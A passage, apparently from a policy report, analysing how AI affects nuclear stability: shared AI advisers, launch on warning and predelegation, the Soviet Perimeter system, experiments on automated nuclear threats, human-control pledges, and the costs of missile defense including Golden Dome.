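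A simulation needs much less realism to expose a weak assumption than to predict a war, which requires getting the frequency of each outcome roughly right. It can expose the assumption by producing one plausible course of events that planners had overlooked and can then examine themselves. Planners would learn more by running several different models, with and without deadlines, than by repeating the same game with one model. A government could run 10,000 games, find that its plan succeeds in 9,500, and mistakenly report a 95 percent chance of success. Running more games makes that figure more precise, but it cannot correct a mistake in the rules that all the games share.

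### Sharing the adviser with the enemy

Geist and Lohn also considered whether a state might share its advisory system with its adversary. The adversary could ask how the system would advise its owner to respond to a blockade, a cyberattack or an invasion, and could abandon a planned move if the system would recommend nuclear use in response. Many crises become dangerous because one side misjudges what the other will tolerate, and sharing the system could help correct that mistake before anyone acted on it.

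However, sharing the adviser would also reveal how much aggression its owner would tolerate before escalating. Suppose the system recommends sanctions if the adversary seizes one island, conventional force if it seizes two, and a nuclear threat if it seizes three. An adversary that had planned to take all three might now settle for one, which is a gain. But an adversary that had been too cautious to take any would learn that seizing the first island would bring only sanctions. Sharing the adviser could therefore make nuclear war less likely and smaller attacks more common. States that rely on an enemy's uncertainty to protect distant allies would probably consider this a bad trade-off.

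The instability that Jensen and colleagues measured would make the system's advice somewhat harder for an adversary with a copy to predict. If the system recommended force in three runs out of five, the adversary could not be sure what advice the leader would receive. But it could learn the odds by running its copy a thousand times, and a system erratic enough to leave the adversary uncertain would be a poor adviser for its owner. The leader might also ignore the advice, in which case the adversary would have learned much less about the leader than about the software.

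As with tracking software, the adversary could not be sure it had received the real version, and the owner would be tempted to hand over one that recommends harsher responses. The real version would also help the adversary find inputs that mislead the system.

A more limited system might keep some of the benefit. In Payne's games, accidents occurred in 86 percent of matches, and the opponent never learned that the escalation was unintended. Two governments could agree in advance on what evidence would show that a launch or explosion was an accident, and use a shared program to check it. The program would not need information about which islands either side would fight for. But each government would have to share data from its own forces with the other during a crisis, when it would be most afraid of revealing where those forces were.

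## Speed, delegation and human control

Leaders need time to question an AI adviser or send a message to a rival. Yet militaries want AI largely because it shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, called this operating at "machine speed". A government that expects its enemy to fight this way may decide in advance under what conditions to use nuclear weapons, and let officers or machines carry out that decision.

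### How a faster war reaches nuclear weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a country in a fast conventional war may fear losing so quickly, or losing its leaders so early, that nobody will have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Suppose the country has 60 mobile launchers and the enemy is destroying five an hour with conventional missiles. The country would lose ten during a two-hour cabinet meeting. If AI-guided targeting raised the rate to 25 an hour, it would lose 50, and its leader would have a strong reason to cut the meeting short even though no nuclear weapon was on its way.

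A government that fears a nuclear attack could destroy its missiles or cut off its leaders can prepare in three ways. Launch on warning allows it to fire missiles before they are destroyed, but leaves only minutes to judge whether the warning is true. Predelegation allows commanders to retaliate after the leaders have died or lost contact, but it gives more people the authority to launch. If ten commanders each have an independent 1 percent chance of misusing that authority in a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 percent. Automatic retaliation works even if nobody survives to order it, but it removes anyone who might notice a mistake.

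Governments adopted delegated launch authority and launch on warning long before modern AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The United States can also launch its silo missiles on warning. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" because several independent sensors would have to confirm the attack first. Su and colleagues call the term misleading because the missiles would still leave before any enemy warhead exploded.

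Other states may also be moving toward launch on warning. Washington cites China's new silos as evidence that China wants to launch on warning, and in 2020 a retired colonel of China's missile force said the country could already retaliate before enemy warheads landed. Some analysts think India is building this ability too, partly by storing missiles in canisters with their warheads attached. Su and colleagues find no direct link so far between AI and these efforts, though many nuclear states have explored using AI for early warning. If AI does make governments hastier, it will mostly do so by strengthening habits they already have.

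Fast machines can also react to each other. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though prices later recovered. Two navies' drones and defenses could similarly escalate a skirmish before their officers understood what had started it, and any loss of ships would be permanent.

### When conventional strikes hit nuclear systems

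Many sensors, communications systems and missiles serve both conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI cites American early-warning satellites, which detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones and can trigger missile defenses. Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has good military reasons to attack these systems, even if it wants to avoid a nuclear war.

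SIPRI calls escalation inadvertent when the attacker meant to strike but did not foresee how the other side would react. Accidental escalation comes from mistaken or unauthorized acts. Tighter control over weapons helps prevent accidents, but it does not prevent a deliberate strike on a satellite whose nuclear role the attacker has underestimated.

The loss of a shared system is hard to interpret. Suppose a leader in a conventional war thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear attack, and that an enemy preparing one would disable the warning satellites 90 percent of the time. If the satellites also support missile defense, an enemy with purely conventional aims might disable them 30 percent of the time, so losing them would raise the leader's estimate from 5 to about 14 percent. If the satellites served only nuclear forces, a conventional attacker might disable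 them 1 percent of the time, and losing them would raise the estimate to about 83 percent. Sharing makes each loss less alarming, but it makes a conventional attacker 30 times as likely to disable the satellites.

Whatever the attacker's motive, a country that loses its satellites in the middle of a war must judge the next alarm from radar alone. It no longer has the independent check that makes false alarms easiest to recognize.

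AI could make such strikes more common by helping attackers break into satellites and their ground stations. A targeting program could also recommend them. If it ranks sites by military value, it may put a shared command post near the top because so many forces depend on it. Officers can tell the program to exclude nuclear sites only if they know which sites those are.

India and Pakistan came close to this situation in May 2025. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026)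 cites the attack as a case of AI-enabled weapons striking nuclear infrastructure.

The danger in this attack came more from the location of Pakistan's command centers than from autonomy, since people in the Indian government presumably chose the base. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. But faster software could not have answered the adviser's question, because a radar track does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries. A BrahMos flies roughly a kilometer per second, so detecting it 60 kilometers farther away would have given Pakistan about another minute. Moving the command centers away from air bases would have made the question less urgent. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, and the fighting ended within days.

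### Would governments give up control?

Horowitz, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and served as a senior Pentagon official until 2024, also argues that this danger is exaggerated. Militaries like full control over their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. Nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war has gone badly and that time is short, so a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that mixed conventional and nuclear command systems complicate this argument.

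The objection is convincing about machines that launch on their own, but less so about launch on warning and predelegation. Leaders who wanted control just as much accepted both during the Cold War because they feared that an enemy might kill them before they could use their authority. Faster weapons would strengthen that fear. A plan that assumes defeat would take three weeks may also be of little use if the war lasts only three days.

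The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who could join a coup or refuse an order to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that such rulers may come to favor algorithms that reduce the number of people needed to carry out a launch. That would give them a reason to automate how forces carry out a launch order, but not to let a machine decide whether to give one. They may also distrust the programmers who build these systems.

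### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known attempt to automate part of nuclear retaliation is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked its communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Most accounts add that it would have fired rockets that transmitted the launch order to the missile forces.

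On this description, Perimeter was closer to predelegation than to Kahn's doomsday machine, because a machine controlled when authority was transferred but a person still decided whether to launch. Analysts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz notes both disputes in the article on strategic stability, but Horowitz and Schwartz treat the deployment as fact and add that the system may still be active in some form. It is also uncertain how much of a check the official could have been, since someone in a bunker who knew only that a bomb had apparently exploded and that Moscow was not answering would have had little basis for refusing to launch.

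Perimeter had advantages over launch on warning. A leader who trusted it would have had less reason to fire at the first alarm, since killing the leadership would no longer have prevented retaliation. It also waited for an explosion, which is harder to mistake than a radar echo.

But its safeguards would have been weaker in a conventional war. Suppose that on a given day in peacetime the sensors have a one in 10,000 chance of falsely reporting an explosion, and the link to the leadership has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing. Both would happen on the same day once in 10 million days. If conventional strikes on shared communications raise the chance of the link failing to one in two, both would happen once in 20,000 days, or 500 times as often. The strikes might also make the sensors less reliable.

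*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attack. They worry that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond. But American submarines at sea can fire after those missiles land, as long as they receive a valid order. Better-protected communications and a clear line of succession could ensure that they do, without giving the decision to a machine.

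### Does confidence in retaliation make states cautious?

Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less willing it will be to take risks with AI, because it has less to gain from dangerous uses that may offer speed or endurance but are less reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents this as a hypothesis to be tested in the coming years. The evidence on the four countries it discusses is mixed.

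The United States best fits the pattern of a country with a secure nuclear force keeping humans in control. It has a large submarine force, and in its 2022 nuclear policy review it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. While the B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of the country's nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard, particularly for nuclear missions. But the nuclear force does use AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs that force, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, for analyzing large amounts of data. The United States also keeps the option of launching on warning, before an attack lands, even though its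 submarines could retaliate afterward.

Russia is harder to explain. Its many mobile launchers and submarines should make it one of the states most confident of being able to retaliate, yet it developed Perimeter and the nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its weak conventional forces, which make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about retaliation. If either cause can explain risky behavior, Russia's record does little to support the prediction about second-strike confidence.

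Pakistan has reason to consider automating nuclear decisions because its territory is small, its neighbor India is stronger, and it would have very little warning of an attack. Its known responses so far have been more traditional. It is developing missiles that carry several warheads, partly to get through Indian missile defenses, and in 2024 it endorsed an international document that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The endorsement required little of Pakistan, which could quietly ignore it, but there is no public sign that Pakistan has automated any nuclear decision.

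North Korea has even more reason to fear a disarming strike. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a computer, so the law is clearer evidence of predelegation than of AI. The law still fits the broader idea that insecure states give up control more readily.

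Insecurity does not have to lead to automation, though. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and other technologies might expose American submarines. The report proposed mobile land-based missiles, which would give people more time. A rich country with a lot of land can do this more easily than Pakistan or North Korea can.

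### Testing an automated threat

A state might also automate a nuclear launch to frighten others into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A computer would carry it out regardless, unless someone had programmed it to take that danger into account. Schelling compared such a commitment to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and one throws the steering wheel out the window so that the other has to swerve.

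Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on 800 British adults in September 2023. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would make it, with an AI system launching automatically if Russian early warning detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

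Participants who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more willing to back down. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. But they also put the chance of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher.

A second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 participants, removed the sentences about whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

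In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz put both threats to 117 members of the British Parliament.

| What the members of Parliament estimated or preferred | Putin decides | A computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.8 | 3.0 |

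Only the third difference was statistically significant, and it was small. By another measure, the members were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought they could more easily explain to voters why they had backed down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarizes the experiments as showing that automation made threats more credible. That is true of the public but not of the politicians, whose views matter more in a crisis.

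Making the threat explicit had a larger effect on the politicians' beliefs than automating it. When Putin warned NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent, about four points lower than for either explicit threat. A leader who wanted to frighten them could therefore get most of the effect by making an explicit threat without automating it.

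The experiments probably overstate what automation would achieve, because participants were told that the system was real and switched on. An actual government would suspect a bluff. If people thought there was a 30 percent chance that the system existed, and their reactions shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point effect found among the public would fall to about 3.7 points. Russia could try to prove its claim by demonstrating the system, but that would also help NATO find ways to deceive or disable it.

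### Threats that nobody can call back

Automating a nuclear launch makes the threat believable by removing the person who might refuse to carry it out, but that person might also have noticed that the machine had made a mistake. If Putin could cancel an automated launch, the threat would be weaker because NATO could hope that he would, but if he couldn't, one false radar track over Estonia could start a nuclear war.

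Suppose an automatic launch system halves the yearly chance of an enemy attack from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. If errors set it off more often than once in 2,000 years, it causes more nuclear wars than it prevents. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is lower than that, its owner would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch. Tests on simulated attacks could reveal some faults much sooner, but only faults the testers thought to look for.

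A human veto would reduce the danger but also weaken the threat. The more likely a person is to stop a mistaken launch, the more an enemy may hope that the same person will stop an intended one. This matters less when the threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack on a country's cities. A government would hardly need automation to make that threat believable, provided it still had the weapons and a way to order their use. Automation adds more to a threat like the one over Estonia, which no sensible leader would want to carry out, so automation is more useful for aggression than for defense.

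Such a commitment also works only if the other side can still back down. If NATO also had a machine that retaliated automatically for any Russian nuclear launch, neither government could stop the exchange once an error had started it. A state can commit itself first, but it cannot be sure its rival will notice in time, or that the rival has not secretly done the same.

### What human control requires

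Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop, but Su and colleagues find no shared definition of that phrase or of "human control", so both terms can describe very different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Can stop a launch that the machine has begun | The weapons launch | A dead telephone line counts as consent |
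| Approval | Must authorize the launch | Nothing launches | The person may know only what the machine reports |
| Approval with independent evidence | Can check data that the machine has not processed | Nothing launches | There may be no time to check |
| Approval with independent evidence and time | Can check, consult others and wait | Nothing launches | The weapons have to survive the wait |

The largest practical difference is between letting an officer veto a launch and requiring the officer's approval. If the connection breaks or the officer is too frightened to respond, the launch goes ahead under a veto system but not under an approval system. Requiring approval is therefore safer in a false alarm but could prevent retaliation after a real attack, which is why a state afraid of losing its leaders may prefer a veto.

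Human approval alone can still be a formality. Giving a president three minutes and one AI-generated assessment would meet most promises to keep a human in the loop. But a president who accepted the assessment because of automation bias would in effect leave the decision to the AI.

How long leaders have to decide depends mainly on the weapons. If a government expects to lose its missiles in 20 minutes, no procedure can give its leaders a day to think. Missile submarines that can wait at sea for weeks therefore do more to preserve human control than a rule about who launches the missiles. AI that makes submarines or launchers easier to find would weaken human control even if nobody connected it to a nuclear command system.

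### Pledges and rules in late 2026

Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own. But Perry World House (2026), the University of Pennsylvania research center that Horowitz directs, notes that they have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. Their existing statements and rules differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Commitment | Dangers it covers | Can other states verify it? |
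|---|---|---|
| Statement by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Loss of human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | No |
| Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024 | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | AI starting major military operations by itself, nuclear or conventional | Neither side has explained how |
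| US law, fiscal year 2025 | Fully autonomous American nuclear decisions | No, though Congress can question officials |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Military AI in general, and AI in nuclear command and control | No, and they are not binding |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, 2026 | None, because it agreed on no outcome document | Nothing to verify |

The 2022 statement is the broadest of the nuclear pledges, because "informing" a decision could include early warning and AI recommendations. But as Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan points out in an article for the Arms Control Association, the statement does not mention AI. The American government put almost the same words into a draft declaration on military AI, then dropped them. The final version, which some 60 countries have endorsed, does not refer to nuclear weapons.

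Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but nonbinding. It does not cover AI advice. It also does not restrict launch on warning or predelegation, since both leave the final act to a person.

The newest understanding is broader than the nuclear pledges but vaguer. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This could cover an AI-directed conventional attack on satellites or command posts, which the pledges omit. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that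 neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Human involvement could mean as little as one person approving a list of 500 targets in one minute.

If China keeps its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, it should have less need to act quickly, although a launch-on-warning policy would restore that need. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no pledge to maintain human control over nuclear weapons. Western studies find that Russian experts broadly agree people should remain central to nuclear decisions, but the experts' views do not bind the Kremlin.

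These differences help explain why counts of the pledges vary. SIPRI found in 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control over nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues counted seven in 2026, using a looser standard.

American law is firmer than a joint statement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 among the laws and agreements against fully autonomous nuclear decisions. But Section 1638 applies only to the United States, Congress can change it, and a foreign government would have no way to check whether American software complied.

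The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in 2024 and another on AI in nuclear command and control in 2025. The resolutions express what many governments want but do not oblige nuclear states to change their systems. The NPT review conference was a chance to agree on more. Before it met, a group of non-nuclear states warned in a working paper that weapons aimed at satellites could threaten nuclear command systems. The conference's chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, but the conference still ended without an agreed document in May 2026, three months after New START expired.

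### Agreements that might work better

As with tracking software, a state has no good way to check a rival's command system for forbidden programs. Compliance is easier to judge when an agreement covers conduct that both sides can see.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It would be modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid misreading each other's movements. Governments would share information about autonomous systems they deploy near each other and notify each other when one malfunctions. If a Chinese drone boat rammed an American ship, for example, China could quickly report that it had lost control of the boat and was recalling the others.

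Washington could see whether the message came and whether the other boats turned back, but not whether a software error really caused the ramming. A government that had ordered the ramming would have every reason to blame software. Telling a rival about a fault may also help it improve its own systems or exploit the weakness. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and thinks the naval agreement it is modeled on reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The new agreement would not affect nuclear launch decisions, but it might prevent some of the accidents that lead toward them.

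For launch decisions, Horowitz suggests that states promise to keep a person in control even if they use AI for early warning. This would rule out a fully automatic dead hand. But the states most afraid of a disarming strike are the most likely to want such a system and would be the least willing to sign. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wants a binding agreement among the major nuclear powers and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

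Perry World House is fairly hopeful about such talks. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay useful for years, even if AI changes every few months. Commercial standards for testing AI are also partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programs. The argument about slow adoption is weaker for software that a military can update overnight on equipment it already has.

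Kimball also proposes that nuclear states abandon plans for prompt retaliation. This would directly address the shortage of time, and other states could verify parts of it. Inspectors could confirm, for instance, that a country had removed the warheads from its silo missiles and stored them elsewhere. The country would then need hours to make those missiles ready, whatever its software recommended. But putting the warheads back during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, and a state without submarines or launchers that are safe from attack would be giving up its only quick way to retaliate.

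## Arms racing under uncertainty about AI

A government that fears a first strike can also respond by building more weapons. This takes years, so it has to choose the size of its force before anyone knows how well a rival's tracking software or missile defenses will work. Building too many weapons mostly wastes money, but building too few may leave it without a second-strike capability, so planners have good reason to build against what a rival might achieve. The rival then has to respond to the weapons they actually build.

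### Planning for the worst case

Suppose a state wants 50 of its launchers to survive an attack. It needs 100 if it expects to lose half, and 500 if it plans for losing 90 percent. If an attack would actually destroy 60 percent, 125 would be enough.

| Share the state plans to lose | Launchers it needs | Launchers that survive if the true loss is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 |
| 60% | 125 | 50 |
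| 90% | 500 | 200 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 400 |

The number of launchers needed is 50 divided by the share that survives, so it rises faster as the assumed loss approaches 100 percent. Raising the assumed loss from 50 to 60 percent adds 25 launchers, but raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds 500.

AI makes it harder for planners to settle on a low figure, because a rival can improve its software in months and keep the improvement secret. As the Alarmists warned, fear of the software is enough to make arms competition less stable. Geist and Lohn note that missile defense had this effect even when the technology wasn't viable.

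With missile defense, a state must estimate how many of its surviving missiles interceptors would stop, as well as how many missiles would survive an attack. Suppose it wants 50 single-warhead missiles to reach their targets. It needs 139 if it expects to lose 60 percent in the attack and 10 percent of the rest to interceptors, but 5,000 if it fears losing 90 percent at each stage.

The rival can count the launchers but doesn't know why the state built them. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, a force of 125 single-warhead missiles threatens 62 silos and a force of 500 threatens 250. The rival may conclude that the state is preparing a first strike, and enlarge its own force. Because the state is spending so much to escape the rival's tracking system, the rival may also infer that the system works better than it thought, and invest more in tracking. The state could explain that the extra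 launchers are insurance, but that would reveal what it fears, and the rival might not believe it.

Decoys would be less alarming insurance than missiles because they can't destroy silos, but a government that doubts its decoys would work will still want missiles.

### The cost-exchange ratio

How long such a race continues depends partly on which side can respond more cheaply. *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense* (1986) defines the cost-exchange ratio as what the defense pays to destroy a missile divided by what the offense pays to deploy one more. If the ratio is above 1, the offense can cancel out each improvement in the defense for less than the improvement cost. In 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, required that a missile defense work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it had to cost less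 than overcoming the addition.

*Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev, 2025) estimates the ratio between the costs of defense and offense for a large attack on the United States with land-based missiles. It assumes that the defense would stop 90 percent of the warheads and that the enemy could not easily jam or destroy it. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) puts the cost of an intercontinental missile at $42 million, including its silo and maintenance. A planned ground-based interceptor costs about $487 million, and a ship-based one costs about $60 million, including its share of the cost of the ship's radar and launcher.

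Against a missile with five warheads, five ship-based interceptors, one for each warhead, would cost $300 million, about seven times the cost of the missile, and some would miss. In the best case for the defender, each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, the defense ignores every decoy, and the United States spends 8 times as much as the attacker. If the chance is 50 percent and each warhead travels with two decoys that the defense can't recognize, the United States spends 70 times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the system or of its external sensors.

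Some supporters of missile defense reject Nitze's test. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, observes that Nitze tied it to the prospects for arms control in each of his major speeches on missile defense, and that critics suspected he wanted to trade the program away. Even if the critics were right, his motive wouldn't change the relative costs of offense and defense. A better objection is that a rich country might be willing to spend more on protecting its cities than its opponent spends on threatening them. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, so the United States could conceivably afford to outspend Russia 8 to 1, though not 70 to 1. It has no such economic advantage over China.

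### Could AI reverse the ratio?

Pimpale argues that AI could reduce the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile stayed at $1 million, buying more interceptors would make sense, but that is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

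The argument depends on AI becoming able to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace engineering. Pimpale notes that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields and that AI companies are now training models in electrical engineering. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make such progress easier to believe in than it was when Pimpale wrote in June. But engineering gives slower feedback, since a computer can check a formal proof at once, while a flaw in an interceptor may not appear until a test flight.

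The next premise is that this work accounts for most of the cost. Pimpale examined the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and producing and delivering what they sold the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

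Pimpale expects production costs to fall too, because they include the work of test and manufacturing engineers as well as expensive components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Development and testing account for much of the difference, because manufacturers sell few trackers over which to spread those costs. But an order for thousands of satellites would spread them over many more trackers even without AI. AI may therefore reduce the cost of each additional interceptor, which is the cost used in the cost-exchange ratio, by less than the star tracker example suggests.

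Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival has similar AI, its missiles get cheaper too. The table applies several possible changes to Moric and Kadyshev's two ratios.

| Effect of AI on costs | Ratio if it starts at 8 | Ratio if it starts at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 70 |
| The defender's fall to a third | 2.7 | 23 |
| The defender's fall to a tenth | 0.8 | 7 |
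| The defender's fall to a tenth, the attacker's to half | 1.6 | 14 |
| Both sides' fall to a tenth | 8 | 70 |

In these cases, the defender comes out ahead only if its costs fall tenfold, the attacker's don't fall, and the interceptors can ignore decoys. AI might help identify decoys, but space has hardly any air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so the two can follow almost the same path. The defender may also see a particular decoy for the first time during the attack.

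Physical tests set another limit. Even if the target never changed, engineers would need 29 successful intercepts in a row to be 95 percent confident that an interceptor works at least 90 percent of the time. The existing ground-based interceptors have hit their targets in 56 percent of tests, all of which were scripted. AI could help engineers design better tests and learn more from each one, but engineers would still have to carry out the flight tests.

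The defender would then have to build and launch the interceptors while its rivals watched. Pimpale accepts that a lagging state could use this time to build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, or try to sabotage the leader's AI. But Pimpale replies that each new silo might cost the lagging state more to build than it costs the leader to defeat.

A similar forecast has failed before. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that cheaper computers, sensors and space launches were shifting the cost ratio toward defense, and that missiles would benefit much less because they relied on mature technology. Computers and launches have since become far cheaper, yet Moric and Kadyshev still find that the attacker has a large advantage. The old forecast's failure shows that cheaper components alone are not enough to give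 defense the advantage. It does not refute the new forecast, because AI that does engineering is a different kind of change.

Pimpale's case is stronger for the few missiles that survive a first strike. Even Moric, who is otherwise scathing about missile defense, concedes that it might intercept them. A rival that fears both AI tracking and cheap interceptors therefore has more reason to build up its arsenal than either would give it alone.

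### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a much larger missile defense. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages in September. The first, due by 2028, would combine existing systems for a narrower goal, defending against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

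Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. Golden Dome's deputy director says its command software has passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details are scarce. Funding is also uncertain. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $398 million in ordinary funding and $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader considers unlikely. Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead.

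Estimates of the total cost vary widely, and they cover different periods and systems. Guetlein's is $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a $3.6 trillion estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization. Guetlein attributes CBO's figure to the secrecy of the design and complains that CBO didn't consult his office, according to *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The budget office's head of national security analysis says the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings.

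Interceptors in space account for about 60 percent of CBO's total cost estimate. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO's design has 7,800 of them, at an average of $22 million each, and could engage only ten missiles at once. Each interceptor would last about five years because of its low orbit, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

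So many satellites are needed because each is over the right place only briefly. An interceptor has to reach the missile while the missile's engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) model this in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* using the interceptor's speed, the missile's burn time, and the "release time", the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the burn time left when it launches.

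An interceptor with a speed of 4 kilometers per second and a release time of 30 seconds can reach 640 kilometers if the missile burns for 190 seconds, but only 280 kilometers if it burns for 100 seconds. With the shorter burn, each interceptor covers about a fifth of the area, so the defender needs about five times as many. Stein and colleagues calculate that stopping four of these faster-burning missiles from North Korea would require more than 5,000 interceptors. North Korea may not be able to build such missiles yet.

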